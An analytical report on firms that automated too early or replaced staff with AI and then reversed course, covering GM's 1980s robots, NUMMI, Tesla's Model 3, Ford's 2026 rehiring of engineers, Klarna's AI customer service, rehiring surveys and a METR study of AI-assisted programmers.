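Roger Smith became GM's chief executive in 1981 and blamed labour costs for much of the company's trouble with Japanese rivals. He told the car workers' union that every extra dollar in wages made a thousand more robots look practical, according to the Tuck School of Business' *GM and the Great Automation Solution*. GM had 302 robots in 1980 and wanted 14,000 by the end of the decade, Assembly Magazine reported.

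The Hamtramck plant in Detroit opened in 1985. It cost $500 million and had 260 robots and 50 automated guided vehicles, which carry cars between workstations without a driver. These figures come from *GM's Plants*, part of a University of Texas student project that drew on The Economist and other magazines.

The University of Texas' *Results*, from the same project, describes the plant's first year. Robots smashed cars, damaged each other, fitted the wrong parts and sprayed paint in the wrong places. The guided vehicles often broke down. The computers monitoring the equipment produced more data than the workers had time to read, so the workers could not adjust the robots soon enough. After a year the plant was still running at half its capacity.

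Susumu Uchikawa, a Toyota adviser, had warned GM against combining so much untested automation with a new workforce, according to Lean Blog's *GM Spent $90 Billion on Automation* (2016). Accounts differ on the best-known story, that the robots painted each other. The industry analyst Maryann Keller described seeing it, according to IndustryWeek's *IW Best Plants Profile*. But an engineer who worked with the plant in the late 1980s commented on Lean Blog that some spray may have landed on other robots, and suspected that people had embellished the rest.

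Running at half capacity probably did more damage than stray paint, because it doubled the plant's cost per car. Robert Lutz, a senior executive at several car makers, told Tuck that automated plants could pay for themselves only at full capacity. He added that GM had removed assembly workers but needed technicians, who cost more. In 1986, The Christian Science Monitor's *GM's downshifts big plans for high-tech wonders in its plants* reported that two of GM's newest automated plants employed more people and were less productive than many of its US rivals' older factories.

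GM then scaled back its automation. It had planned to build its next family cars on guided vehicles that moved between independent work stations, but it returned to an ordinary assembly line because the computers and vehicles still had too many faults. At Hamtramck, the plant manager Larry Tibbitts recalled that simply removing unproved and misapplied technology improved production. He gave more credit to involving the employees, who reduced the number of faults per car by 73% between 1986 and 1991, according to IndustryWeek. The improvement looks larger because the plant started from a very low point.

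### What GM's billions bought

Estimates of GM's spending range from $40 billion to $90 billion, partly because they cover different things. *Management Practices, Relational Contracts, and the Decline of General Motors* (Helper and Henderson, 2014) cites a figure that includes the companies GM bought. GM's finance chief, F. Alan Smith, gave a higher total in 1986 by adding past and planned spending.

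| Amount | Period | What it covers | Source |
|---|---|---|---|
| $40–45 billion | Early 1980s plan | Automating and modernising factories and updating car models | Tuck |
| Over $45 billion | 1980–85 | Acquisitions and automation | Helper and Henderson |
| $42 billion | 1980–87 | Re-equipping old factories and building seven new ones | University of Texas |
| About $80 billion | 1980–89 | $45 billion already spent on the car business, plus $34.7 billion of planned investment | Finance chief, quoted by Tuck |
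| $90 billion | Ten years | Described as automation, without a breakdown | Lean Blog |

These figures cover more than robots, because a car maker has to replace worn-out equipment and retool for new models even if it automates nothing. At an assumed $200,000 each, the 14,000 robots GM wanted would have cost $2.8 billion. Software, conveyors and guided vehicles pushed the cost of automation higher, but the totals are still a poor measure of what GM lost by automating too soon.

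GM's finance chief pointed out that $34.7 billion could have bought Toyota and Nissan instead. GM's internal reports showed that the Japanese cost advantage had not changed after four years of heavy spending.

### The same workers without the robots

GM already had a cheaper example to follow. In 1984 it formed a joint venture with Toyota, New United Motor Manufacturing Inc. (NUMMI), in a California factory that GM had closed two years earlier. The plant had been one of GM's least productive. More than 20% of its workers were often absent without an excuse, and the workforce had over 1,000 unresolved grievances.

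Toyota kept most of the workforce. When production began, 99% of NUMMI's assembly workers and 75% of its skilled tradespeople had worked at the old plant. The new managers installed relatively ordinary equipment but reorganised the work. They cut the number of job categories, put people in teams and gave them more power to stop the line when they saw a problem, according to the University of Texas' *Failure Reasons*.

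Helper and Henderson report that NUMMI reached productivity and quality comparable to those of Toyota's plants in Japan. GM's plant in Framingham, Massachusetts, needed nearly twice as many hours to assemble a car as Toyota's Takaoka plant, even after researchers adjusted for differences in the work. If NUMMI came close to Takaoka, it needed little more than half the labour of a plant like Framingham. The Christian Science Monitor described NUMMI's productivity and quality as the best of any GM plant in the United States. *Failure Reasons* claims only that NUMMI was as productive as GM's high-tech factories, but NUMMI achieved that without buying the robots they used.

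Comparing NUMMI with Hamtramck is not quite fair, because NUMMI built a small car based on the Toyota Corolla, while Hamtramck built Cadillacs and Buicks. A car that is easy to build takes less labour, whether people or robots assemble it. The engineer who commented on Lean Blog once spent a day fitting air-conditioning compressors at Hamtramck. Workers could attach the hoses before installing the compressor on one engine, but they had no room to do so on another, and he could not keep up. Warranty records later showed three times as many leaks at the hose on the second engine, so GM changed the design.

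### Bad management or bad machines?

Helper and Henderson argue that GM declined mainly because of how it managed people and suppliers. A worker on a GM line repeated one small task about every 60 seconds, and a separate department inspected the finished cars. A Toyota worker could do six to eight jobs, looked for ways to improve them and stopped the line if something was wrong.

Workers' power to stop the line depends on trust. Stopping the line for a popular model could cost $10,000 a minute in lost profit, so managers had to trust workers' judgement, and workers had to believe that managers would not punish them for using it. No written contract can list every situation in which a worker should stop the line, so both sides have to rely on an unwritten understanding, which economists call a relational contract. Helper and Henderson think GM's history made such contracts hard to build. In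 1984, GM proposed more teamwork, but a leaked memo suggested that it planned to use the new arrangements to cut jobs. A worker who expected job cuts would have had good reason to keep quiet about a faster way of doing the work.

GM also misunderstood what it was copying. One vice president ordered a manager to photograph every square inch of NUMMI and make another plant look the same. GM's Van Nuys plant in California adopted some of NUMMI's practices, but they helped much less than they had at NUMMI, and GM soon closed the plant.

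This account makes it hard to blame GM's workers, since Toyota did well with nearly the same people. It is a weaker defence of the robots, because GM could have managed people badly and also bought machines before they were ready. Separating the effects of bad management and premature automation requires evidence from many more plants.

### The International Assembly Plant Study

That evidence came from a worldwide study of car factories that grew out of John Krafcik's research on NUMMI. In *Integrating Technology and Human Resources for High Performance Manufacturing*, MacDuffie and Krafcik (1992) compared 62 plants that made non-luxury cars. They called a plant "lean" if it kept few spare parts and little repair space, which exposed problems quickly, and trained its workers to solve them. Mass-production plants kept larger stocks and gave workers narrower jobs.

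The table shows the average hours of work needed to build a car, adjusted for differences between products, and the number of assembly defects per 100 cars.

| | Less automated | More automated |
|---|---|---|
| Mass production | 41 hours, 104 defects | 30 hours, 79 defects |
| Lean production | 35 hours, 73 defects | 22 hours, 49 defects |

MacDuffie and Krafcik concluded that a plant needs lean production to use high levels of automation effectively, but their averages suggest that robots helped mass-production plants nearly as much as lean ones. The more automated plants needed 11 fewer hours per car under mass production and 13 fewer under lean production, and the difference in defects was about 25 in both cases. The sample also included very few lean plants with little automation.

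The stronger evidence comes from the six factories that did best on both productivity and quality, which had automated 36% of their production steps. Another six that were productive but had poor quality had automated almost as much, 32%. The two groups differed far more in how they organised work. On a 100-point scale of leanness, the first group scored 82 and the second 35. Organisation seems to have mattered more than additional machines once a factory was moderately automated.

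The study measured hours of labour but not costs. If an hour of labour cost $25, saving 11 hours would be worth $275 a car, and a plant whose extra machinery cost $400 a car would look more productive while losing $125 on each one. GM was probably right that robots could save labour, but these figures can't show whether the robots were worth buying.

A second round of the study in 1993 and 1994 covered 88 plants and looked at each stage of production separately. *From Fixed to Flexible* (MacDuffie and Pil, 1996) found that automation clearly reduced the labour needed for welding and painting. Final assembly, in which people fit parts such as seats, wheels and dashboards into the painted body, employed about 60% of production workers. That made it tempting to automate, but plants had automated only 1–2% of it. Machines that did whole assembly tasks were expensive, and maintaining them often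 took as much labour as they saved.

Some equipment failed as much as 30% of the time, and plants worked overtime or added a third shift to make up for it. MacDuffie and Pil saw factories in every region removing machines that were unreliable or too complicated. Guided vehicles became less popular because they cost too much and took up too much space. Simple aids did better. Many plants used inexpensive carts that carried parts and tools alongside the moving car, which saved workers a lot of walking.

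In the second round, more automation was associated with fewer defects, even after MacDuffie and Pil accounted for work practices and the age of the car's design. They report no such relationship in the first round, although the simple averages above suggest one. They think firms had learned to use their new machines better and remove the ones that caused trouble.

### Tesla's arithmetic

Two decades later, Tesla tried to automate final assembly in the factory that once housed NUMMI. Analysts at Bernstein, an investment research firm, doubted that this could pay even if the robots worked. Business Insider's *The robots are killing Tesla* (2018) quotes their estimate.

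They assumed that final assembly takes ten hours of labour per car and that an ordinary plant automates less than 5% of it. If Tesla automated half, it would save about five hours of labour per car at $30 an hour, but it would need an hour of a robot engineer's time at $100. Tesla also appeared to have spent $4,000 more than a normal plant per car of annual capacity, which it would spread over the seven years it expected to build the model.

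| | Effect on the cost of one car |
|---|---|
| Five hours of assembly work saved | −$150 |
| One hour of an engineer's time | +$100 |
| Extra equipment ($4,000 ÷ 7) | +$571 |
| Total | +$521 |

The engineer's pay offsets two-thirds of the saving in wages, but the equipment costs more. If the robots did all ten hours of work and needed no engineer, they would save $300, still far less than they cost. For Tesla to break even by automating half the work, assembly workers would have to cost about $134 an hour. Even if the extra equipment were free, this would be so-so automation, with a net saving of $50 on $300 of labour.

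The estimate also assumes that the plant runs at full capacity. In spring 2018 Tesla was making about 2,000 Model 3s a week, while its target was 5,000. If the target was also the plant's capacity, the extra equipment cost about $1,430 per car at 2,000 cars a week. Lutz described the same problem at GM.

Bernstein's figures are rough. Few outsiders had seen the production line, and Tesla had also automated other stages, such as battery assembly, so final assembly may not account for the whole $4,000. The calculation also leaves out possible benefits, such as fitting more production into the same building. But for the $50 saving to cover the equipment, the equipment would have to cost about $350 per car of yearly capacity, less than a tenth of the $4,000.

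Robots also missed problems that people notice. They can tighten every bolt equally well but don't detect a crooked thread or a faulty seal, according to Bernstein analysts cited in Quartz's *How Tesla "shot itself in the foot" by hyper-automating Model 3 production* (2018). An assembly worker who fits a seal also inspects it, though the budget doesn't list the inspection. A firm that replaces the worker loses that inspection and may have to pay for it separately. The analysts blamed automation for wind noise and loose trim in Teslas but offered no direct proof.

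Elon Musk, Tesla's chief executive, accepted that the company had automated too much. "Humans are underrated," he wrote on Twitter. He told CBS that Tesla had removed a "crazy, complex network of conveyor belts" because it did not work. Tesla reached 5,000 Model 3s in a week at the end of June 2018, partly by adding an assembly line in a large tent.

The recovery doesn't show how much harm the robots had done, because Tesla was fixing several problems at once. But delay was probably the largest cost. At 5,000 cars a week, robots that saved a net $50 a car would save Tesla $13 million a year. If Tesla earned $5,000 on each car before fixed costs, falling 3,000 cars short in one week would cost it $15 million.

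### What happened at Ford

Ford's case is more recent and often misunderstood. In June 2026, Ford announced that it had added about 350 veteran engineers over three years to deal with persistent quality problems. Many were former employees and others came from suppliers, according to Transport Topics' *Ford Has Been Rehiring Quality Inspectors as AI Falls Short*. *Ford rehired 350 engineers to fix what its AI systems got wrong* (Stan, 2026) describes them as rehired, newly hired or promoted.

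Charles Poon, a Ford vice president, said the company had mistakenly thought it could give AI its design requirements and get a high-quality product. Kumar Galhotra, the chief operating officer, said Ford had relied more and more on automated quality systems without getting the results it wanted. Stan reports that experienced people had left before the company could build their knowledge into the systems.

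Some accounts turned this into a story about mass dismissals. Bradley (2026), in *Ford Replaced Engineers With AI But Had To Hire Them Back*, reported that Ford had fired many of its engineers in favour of AI. The OECD's *Ford Rehires Veteran Engineers After AI Quality Control Failures Lead to Recalls* (2026), an AI incident database entry with an AI-generated summary, also says Ford replaced engineers with AI. Poon was vague about why people had left, so Ford may have let some go because it expected AI to do their work. But the 350 can't all have been dismissed for that reason, since some came from suppliers and others had never left.

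Ford also kept using AI. The veterans run compulsory weekly reviews of new designs, train younger engineers and reprogram the AI tools. *Ford on why it hired 350 ‘gray beard’ engineers* (Rogelberg, 2026) reports that more than 1,000 cameras in 33 plants check details such as hose and electrical connections. When the system finds a fault, it alerts a worker, who corrects it before the part moves on. Ford thus partly reversed its automation, returning the judgements that AI had handled badly to people and leaving the repetitive checks to AI.

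Ford's quality has improved by some measures. In a 2026 survey by the market research firm J.D. Power, Ford owners reported 152 problems per 100 cars in the first 90 days of ownership, the fewest for any mainstream brand (*Connectivity Problems Hamper Major Improvements in New-Vehicle Quality*, 2026). That was 41 fewer than a year earlier, according to DBusiness' *Ford Tops JD Power Initial Quality Study for First Time Since 2010*. The industry average fell by 17, from 192 to 175.

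The engineers may deserve only part of the credit. Ford also combined its engineering, manufacturing, supply and quality teams into one organisation in 2023, and it improved its software and engines. Ford says it now runs new code through hundreds of thousands of automated tests, so some of the gain may have come from more automation. The survey counts annoyances as well as breakdowns, and better cupholders contributed more than anything else to the industry's improvement in 2026.

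Ford's savings on repairs are also hard to attribute to any one change. Ford said in a statement carried by FOX 13 that its warranty costs fell in 2025 and should fall again in 2026. Jim Farley, the chief executive, put the benefit from lower warranty and recall costs at hundreds of millions of dollars. Those costs depend on every change Ford made, and on cars it sold years ago. Ford's many recalls don't prove that its AI failed, either, because some of the recalled cars may predate the AI.

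Ford remained the most recalled car maker in the United States. Galhotra expects recalls to fall as newer cars replace older ones but could not say when. Motor1 reported that in mid-2026 Ford was on course for fewer recalls than the year before, but that they might cover more vehicles.

The engineers could be a good investment even if they caused only a small part of the improvement. At an assumed $250,000 each, 350 engineers cost $87.5 million a year. Rogelberg reports that recalls were costing Ford $4.8 billion a year by mid-2024, so a 2% reduction in that cost would more than cover the engineers.

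### Speed, order and expertise

GM's managers came to think they had moved too fast. Richard LeFauve, who ran GM's new Saturn division, cut its first production target by more than half. He wanted "a schedule that allows you to solve every problem that pops up," he told The Christian Science Monitor. If GM's early losses had been the bottom of a J-curve, productivity should have recovered as people learned to use the machines. Yet research that Tuck cites found that GM's plant productivity declined between 1984 and 1991, a long time to go without a recovery. Falling sales may explain some of the decline.

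Waiting would have helped with some machines more than others. By 1993 and 1994, most plants had automated over 80% of their welding, so a firm that bought welding robots in the early 1980s was at worst a few years early. Final assembly was still only 1–2% automated then and, on Bernstein's figures, typically less than 5% automated in 2018, so GM would still have been too early if it had waited thirty years. When a firm should automate a task depends on whether it resembles welding, where the work repeats exactly, or final assembly, where parts vary slightly and someone has to notice.

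MacDuffie and Krafcik observed on their visits that the most successful car makers organised their work well before they automated. They did not test this order statistically, and their averages suggest that robots also saved labour in plants that never became lean. But reorganising work is cheaper than buying robots and easier to undo. A firm also learns from it which tasks are worth automating. For example, two-thirds of plants used machines to seal and fit windscreens, because people often made mistakes in that job and it was easy to automate.

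It also matters who gets the machines working. In mass-production plants, specialists or the supplier usually installed new equipment and fixed its early faults, then took what they had learned to the next job. Lean plants often gave this work to the people who would run the machines. Japanese factories called the small improvements these workers made afterwards "giving wisdom to the machine." Ford's veterans do something similar when they correct its AI tools, but Ford had to look for them because it had let people with that knowledge leave.

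In 2026 GM again added robots at Hamtramck, now called Factory Zero. About 50 of them help people attach body panels, the Miami Herald reported. They are closer to the simple aids that worked in the 1990s than to the automation in the 1985 factory. But GM had already cut more than 1,000 jobs there and scaled back its plans for electric cars, and the local union president described his members as "disgusted." Workers who think the robots will take the remaining jobs have little reason to help GM improve the robots.

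## Did replacing customer-service staff save money, and how often was it reversed?

Klarna, which lets shoppers pay in instalments, is the best-known example of a firm that handed customer service to AI and then hired people again. But six months after that reversal, its AI was doing more work than before, and the company was still reporting large savings. Nobody knows how often other firms reverse their cuts. Most estimates come from companies that sell recruitment, staff assessments or workforce planning, and some estimates contradict each other.

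### The work of 700 people

In early 2024, Klarna launched an AI assistant that runs on OpenAI's technology. Customers could still ask for a person. A month later, Klarna (2024) announced that the assistant had held 2.3 million conversations, two-thirds of the company's customer-service chats, and was doing the work of 700 full-time staff. Klarna reported that customers were about as satisfied with the assistant as with people, that repeat enquiries had fallen by 25%, and that customers settled a problem in under two minutes instead of eleven. It expected the assistant to improve its profit by $40 million that year.

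Part of the apparent time saving may come from the assistant getting the easier questions. Suppose a person took five minutes on two-thirds of questions and 23 minutes on the rest, an average of 11. An assistant that answered only the easy ones, in two minutes each, would save three minutes a question, but comparing its time with the person's overall average would give a saving of nine.

The figure of 700 is also hard to interpret because it implies about 3,300 conversations a month per worker, or roughly 20 an hour. People can sustain that rate only if they handle several chats at once or if many chats are very short, such as questions about when a payment is due.

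### What Klarna's accounts show

Klarna had to publish detailed accounts when it applied to sell shares in the United States.

| | 2022 | 2023 | 2024 |
|---|---|---|---|
| Customer service and operations costs | $287 million | $240 million | $203 million |
| Full-time employees at the end of the year | 5,527 | 4,352 | 3,422 |

Fintech Takes, a newsletter about financial technology, points out that Klarna's customer service and operations costs fell by $47 million in the year before the assistant launched and by only $37 million in the year after. If the assistant cut these costs by $40 million in 2024, they would have risen slightly without it. That is possible, because firms tend to make the easiest cuts first, and the value of purchases through Klarna grew by 27% over the two years. But the accounts, which combine customer service with other operations, don't confirm the $40 million.

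The fall in Klarna's employee numbers is weaker evidence. Klarna attributed it to AI, but the workforce shrank by 21% in each of the two years, according to Banking Dive, and the AI assistant did not exist in the first year. Many of the people who answered Klarna's customers were also not its employees, because the company outsourced the work of a few thousand of them, according to EMARKETER's *Klarna backtracks AI customer service plans*.

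Klarna also had a reason to emphasise AI, since it wanted investors to buy its shares. Fortune (2024) reported that Klarna's chief executive, Sebastian Siemiatkowski, had an AI-generated version of himself present the company's results to prove that AI could eventually replace every job. Klarna went from a loss of $244 million in 2023 to a profit of $21 million in 2024, but nearly two-thirds of that improvement came from a $171 million gain on the sale of its checkout business.

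### What Klarna reversed

In May 2025, Siemiatkowski told Bloomberg that Klarna had given too much weight to cost when it organised its customer service. *'AI rebounding'* (Hong, 2026) reports that he acknowledged the company had relied too much on automation. Klarna began recruiting so that customers could always speak to a person.

EMARKETER called this a sharp reversal, but it also reported that the recruits would replace the outsourced workers. So at least part of the plan moved work from outsourced workers to new recruits, rather than from the AI back to people.

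In November 2025, Siemiatkowski said the assistant was doing the work of 853 full-time staff, up from 700 at the start of the year, and had saved $60 million, according to GPA's *Klarna claims AI agent can do the work of 853 employees* (2025). If the $60 million is the total since the launch about 20 months earlier, the savings average $36 million a year, slightly less than Klarna originally forecast. If it is a yearly figure, the savings have grown.

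A year later, a Klarna spokesperson told Hong that people were needed "for complex, sensitive cases" and that the company had begun directly hiring a "small number" of highly skilled staff. Klarna had also given its AI more to do.

Giving the hardest cases to people and letting the agent handle the rest without review can be the cheapest arrangement. At the hypothetical support desk, the agent makes 40 errors in every thousand cases, and a case costs $6.50 without review. Suppose that 30 of those errors fall in the hardest tenth of cases, and that the desk can recognise these cases in advance and give them to people at $6 each.

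| | Cost per thousand cases |
|---|---|
| Agent | $500 |
| People who handle the 100 hardest cases | $600 |
| Ten missed errors in the other 900 | $1,500 |
| Total | $2,600 |

This costs $2.60 a case, compared with $6 for using people for everything and $3.96 for having a good reviewer check all the agent's work. Even if hard cases cost twice as much for people to handle, the average would be $3.20. An outsider would see a firm hiring people back, even though the agent still handled 90% of cases.

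Klarna's first arrangement could have lost money overall if poor service drove customers away. A saving of $40 million was nearly twice the company's 2024 profit but only 1.4% of its revenue. If poor service had cost Klarna 3% of its revenue, or $84 million, and half of that would have been profit, the $42 million loss would have cancelled the saving without appearing in the customer-service budget. There is no public estimate of how many customers Klarna lost, if any.

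Siemiatkowski later played down cost savings. According to The Star's *Europe's AI poster child Klarna taps the brakes on chatbots* (2025), he said when Klarna sold its shares in September 2025 that replacing one supplier's software with AI-built tools had saved about $2 million, but that investors would not care because they were looking for growth.

In 2025, Commonwealth Bank of Australia decided on a smaller cut than Klarna's, replacing 45 customer-service jobs with AI, but then withdrew the decision and called it an "error," according to Information Age's *Companies now rehiring jobs they cut for AI* (2026). In a survey that counts companies, the bank and Klarna would each count as one reversal, even though Klarna kept most of its automation and the bank kept all 45 jobs.

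### AI that helps support workers

A firm can also give AI to its support workers and keep them in charge of the conversation. *Generative AI at Work* (Brynjolfsson, Li and Raymond, 2025) studied 5,172 workers at a company that did this. The tool suggested replies during chats, which the workers could use, change or ignore. The company introduced it gradually, so the study could compare workers who had it with those still waiting for it.

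Workers with the tool resolved 15% more problems an hour on average. Less skilled and less experienced workers gained about 30%, while the best workers became only slightly faster and the quality of their work fell a little. Workers also seem to have learned from the tool, because they remained faster than before when it was temporarily unavailable. This is more hopeful than the studies of fading skill, although it covers only months. The data predate ChatGPT, so a newer tool might help more.

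A 15% gain is small compared with what Klarna claimed. At the support desk, it would cut the cost of a person's time by at most $0.78 a case. If the assistance tool cost $0.50 a case, as the AI agent did, the firm would save at most $0.28. The AI agent saved $2.04 a case with a good reviewer but lost $0.80 with a tired one. Assistance saves less but is less risky, because a person reads every reply before the customer does.

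AI that makes staff faster can still reduce employment, because a team that works 15% faster needs 13% fewer hours to handle the same number of problems. But only 20% of the 321 customer-service leaders surveyed by the consultancy Gartner in October 2025 had reduced staff as they adopted AI, according to TechSpot's *The AI boomerang effect* (2026).

### One in five of whom?

The most widely reported count of reversals comes from a survey published in October 2026 by SHL, which sells employment tests. The survey covered 1,029 employed adults in the United States and 1,007 in the United Kingdom. About 19% of the US respondents and 13% of the UK respondents said that an employer had replaced them with AI and later asked them to return, according to SmarterArticles' *AI Rebounding* (2026).

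Hong's article gives 19.1% as a share of all American respondents, although its headline describes the figure as nearly 20% of "U.S. workers replaced by AI." The arithmetic supports the article's text. If the percentages apply to everyone surveyed, they come to about 330 people in the two countries, or 16% of the sample, which is the combined figure SHL reported.

"One in five" is therefore a share of all the American workers in the survey, not a rate of reversal. Calculating that rate would require the number of people whom AI had replaced, including those whose employers never invited them back. The survey also counted invitations to return, which some people may have declined.

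The result is hard to believe if taken literally, because 19.1% of the roughly 160 million Americans with jobs would be about 30 million people. Challenger, Gray & Christmas, which tracks announced job cuts, found that US employers blamed AI for 54,836 cuts in 2025 and 121,401 in the first ten months of 2026. Many dismissals are never announced, but 30 million is more than 170 times these two totals combined. Some respondents may have counted a change of duties as being replaced, and others may have answered carelessly.

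The sample also left out people still out of work, as SmarterArticles' *Rehired by the Machine That Fired You* (2026) points out. This excludes many workers whose employers did not want them back, so the survey can't show how the typical replaced worker fared.

Among SHL's respondents whose employers had asked them back, 51% wanted a substantial pay rise to return, 42% wanted written guarantees of job security, and 8% (only about 26 people) would have refused any offer. People who need a job may also accept different terms from those they give in a survey.

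Higher pay could make a reversal expensive. If a firm cuts a job that costs $50,000 a year and refills it after six months for $60,000, it saves $25,000 while the job is empty. It then pays an extra $10,000 a year, which uses up the saving two and a half years after the rehire. Redundancy pay, recruitment and the cost of the AI would use it up sooner.

### What managers report

Surveys of managers come closer to measuring a rate of reversal, because most of them start with firms that cut jobs.

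| Survey | Who answered | Result | What the company sells |
|---|---|---|---|
| Robert Half, 2026 | Hiring managers whose firms had cut jobs because of AI | About 32% refilled the same or similar jobs | Recruitment |
| Orgvue, September 2025 | 300 US human resources managers | 32% of firms that cut jobs in expectation of AI savings rehired | Workforce-planning software |
| Careerminds, February 2026 | 600 human resources professionals | 68% of firms that made AI-led layoffs refilled at least a quarter of the jobs | A workforce platform |

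The Robert Half figure is from Hong, the Orgvue figure is from SmarterArticles, and the Careerminds result is from Tilo's *AI rebounding will cost more* (2026). CareerMetrics' *AI Layoffs Are Backfiring* gives the size of the Careerminds sample.

The Careerminds share is more than twice as high as the other two, but it should be lower, because any firm that has refilled a quarter of its jobs has also refilled at least one. Differences in the samples or the wording must explain the gap, and any figure between a third and two-thirds could be roughly right for some group of employers.

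In the Careerminds survey, about 33% of the firms had refilled between a quarter and a half of the jobs they cut, and 36% had refilled more than half. If the rest refilled less than a quarter, and all the firms cut the same number of jobs, then between 26% and 60% of the jobs were refilled overall.

News reports sometimes misstate which group a percentage describes. TechSpot reported an earlier Robert Half result as 29% of the companies surveyed, while Information Age gives a similar share only for managers who had cut a job primarily because of AI. If a fifth of firms had made such cuts, as in Gartner's survey of customer service, and 32% of those firms reversed them, about 6% of all firms would have reversed cuts.

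The companies that ran these surveys all benefit if employers worry about cutting the wrong jobs. Robert Half earns money when firms hire. Innovative Human Capital reports that Careerminds' career expert used its findings to recommend taking stock of workers' skills before layoffs, and mentioned the company's platform. The staffing group Adecco and its subsidiary LHH, which helps companies move staff to other jobs, found that 73% of human resources leaders at organisations that track rehiring costs consider such moves cheaper than firing and rehiring (World Economic Forum, 2026). These interests don't make the results false, but independent researchers have yet to produce a comparable count.

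### Why the jobs came back

In Robert Half's US survey, managers could give several reasons for refilling a job. Of these managers, 40% said the job needed knowledge of the organisation that AI could not replace, 39% mentioned relationships with clients or colleagues, and 38% said the AI needed more human oversight and quality control than they had expected.

The last reason is the closest to the problem of unbudgeted supervision. If 38% of the 32% of firms that refilled jobs gave this reason, about one in eight of all the firms that had cut jobs brought people back at least partly because of oversight. The problem may be more common than that, because a firm can also give the extra checking to the staff it kept. People Matters reports that in another survey, more than half of human resources leaders said their AI needed significantly more human oversight and judgement than they had expected.

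But 39% of the managers Robert Half surveyed also cited growing demand for their firm's products or services. A company that sells more may need more people even if its AI works as planned. Human Resources Director's *How can employers gain trust of workers rehired after AI layoffs?* lists another reason that does not reflect badly on the AI: 37% of employers said their teams had not fully or consistently adopted the tools. These firms may have dismissed people before the remaining staff had learned to use the AI, which would make the dismissals premature even if the AI was good enough.

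Nita Chhinzer, who teaches management at the University of Guelph, told Canadian HR Reporter (*Are you sure you should be cutting those roles?*, 2026) that firms went wrong by cutting jobs before the savings they hoped for had happened. She also thinks out-of-date job descriptions misled them. A description might include answering billing questions but leave out noticing when ten customers complain about the same faulty invoice. A manager who relies on it then compares the AI with only part of the job.

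### Forecasts and the 55% who regret it

Gartner predicts that by 2029 employers will rehire 30% of the workers they replace with AI. In February 2026 it predicted that half of the companies that cut customer-service jobs because of AI would refill them under new titles by 2027. In *Predictions 2026*, the consultancy Forrester expects employers to quietly reverse half of all layoffs attributed to AI, with the jobs returning abroad or at lower wages.

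None of these is a count of jobs that have already returned, although the headline of Stan (2026), *Employers are quietly rehiring the people AI replaced*, presents Forrester's prediction as already happening. Gartner expects rehiring to cost employers more, while Forrester expects them to pay less. Both could be right about different workers, since a firm may have to pay extra for an engineer with rare knowledge but can fill a routine support job in a country with lower wages.

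Forrester is also the usual source for the claim that 55% of employers regret laying off workers because of AI. Stan and Briefly's *AI layoffs to backfire* both credit Forrester with the figure, without giving the question or the number of employers who answered it. The figure probably comes from an Orgvue survey published in April 2025, which found the same percentage. Of the more than 1,000 senior managers Orgvue surveyed, 39% had made employees redundant because of AI, and 55% of that group admitted they had made wrong decisions about the redundancies.

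If that is the origin of the 55%, it amounts to about 21% of the managers surveyed. Managers who think they made the wrong decision about redundancies also don't necessarily regret using AI. They could have dismissed the wrong people, or too many of them, and still be glad they automated the work.

### What a count of reversals misses

We would learn little about the cuts that firms kept from even an accurate count of reversals. If 32% of firms refilled jobs, the other 68% had not done so by the time of the survey. Some of those firms may have automated the work successfully, while in others the remaining staff may be doing it. In the survey that People Matters reported, only 21.4% of human resources leaders said that automation had fully replaced the jobs.

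Some firms will also change their minds later. Just over half of those leaders said their organisations had rehired within six months, and only 2.1% had waited more than a year. These figures may make reversals look quicker than they are, because a firm that cut jobs eight months before a survey cannot yet report a wait of more than a year. Mistakes that take years to emerge, or a slow loss of expertise, would hardly show up in them.

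Firms may also hide their reversals. In an Associated Press article that KSL (2026) carried, Lucy Beaumont of SHL said that shareholders may like the original cuts, which makes it awkward to admit they were a mistake. Firms can also cut staff without layoffs by not replacing people who leave. Klarna, for example, stopped hiring anyone but engineers in December 2023. If a firm that shrinks this way later resumes hiring, a survey about layoffs will miss both the cut and the reversal.

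Jobs that move abroad create the opposite problem. Suppose a company dismisses a support worker in Manchester, finds that its AI can't do the work, and hires someone in Manila for half the pay. A manager could truthfully report that the company refilled the job, even though it never offered the Manchester worker the job back. The company may also have saved money, but because of lower wages, not the AI.

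The largest uncertainty is how many of these layoffs were related to AI. Forrester argues that in some of them AI is not replacing anyone, and executives are cutting jobs because of what they hope it will do later. Information Age cites an analysis that found AI among the reasons for all of the nearly 4,500 Australian technology job cuts in the first three months of 2026. Weak sales, excessive past hiring or a change of strategy probably explained at least some of them.

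Layoffs wrongly blamed on AI can make the reversal rate look higher or lower than it is. Suppose 100 firms blame AI for their job cuts, but only 50 have automated anything and the other 50 are short of money. Later, 10 firms in the first group rehire because the AI disappointed them, and 22 in the second rehire because sales recover. The measured reversal rate across all 100 firms would be 32%, but the rate among firms that used AI to replace people would be 20%. If no firm in the second group rehired, the measured rate would be only 10%.

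A better study would follow the same firms for several years after they announced job cuts and measure their total spending on labour, including contractors and staff abroad. It would also need to track complaints and lost customers, because Klarna's accounts record a $37 million fall in customer-service spending but not how the service changed.

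## How much of the gain from AI agents does checking use up?

Software companies keep better records of quality than most customer-service departments. Programmers usually submit their work as a pull request, a proposed change that a colleague can inspect before merging it into the main version of the program. The company's systems log how long each request waits, who approves it and often whether it later causes a fault. GitHub, a website where programmers share code, reported that AI agents were opening more than 17 million pull requests a month in June 2026, according to Treude and Baltes (2026), in *What Will Replace Pull Requests?*

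At the support desk, review and mistakes used up 63% of the apparent saving when the reviewer was good, and more than the whole saving when the reviewer was tired. Studies of software rarely measure this share directly, but several measure parts of it.

### A trial in which AI slowed programmers down

In the best-known experiment, *Measuring the Impact of Early-2025 AI on Experienced Open-Source Developer Productivity* (Becker, Rush and colleagues, 2025), researchers at the AI evaluation group METR asked 16 experienced programmers to list real tasks from open-source projects they already worked on. For each of the 246 tasks, the researchers decided at random whether the programmer could use AI. The experiment ran from February to June 2025, so its result is weak evidence about today's AI, but the experiment is still useful because the researchers recorded how the programmers spent their time.

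Tasks took 19% longer when the programmers could use AI. They had expected AI to cut their time by 24%, and afterwards they still believed it had saved them 20%. Economists and machine-learning experts had predicted even larger savings.

The programmers accepted fewer than 44% of the AI's suggestions and spent 9% of their time reviewing or cleaning up its output. If a task took 100 minutes without AI and 119 with it, that 9% would be about 11 minutes, more than half of the delay. Even if checking had taken no time, the task would have taken 108 minutes. The programmers also had to write instructions for the AI and wait for its answers, and the AI didn't save them enough other work to make up for that time. Checking probably took more than 9% of their time, because the researchers counted testing and debugging separately.

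The programmers themselves seem to have done most of the extra work. After a colleague reviewed their pull request, they spent about as long on corrections whether or not AI had been available.

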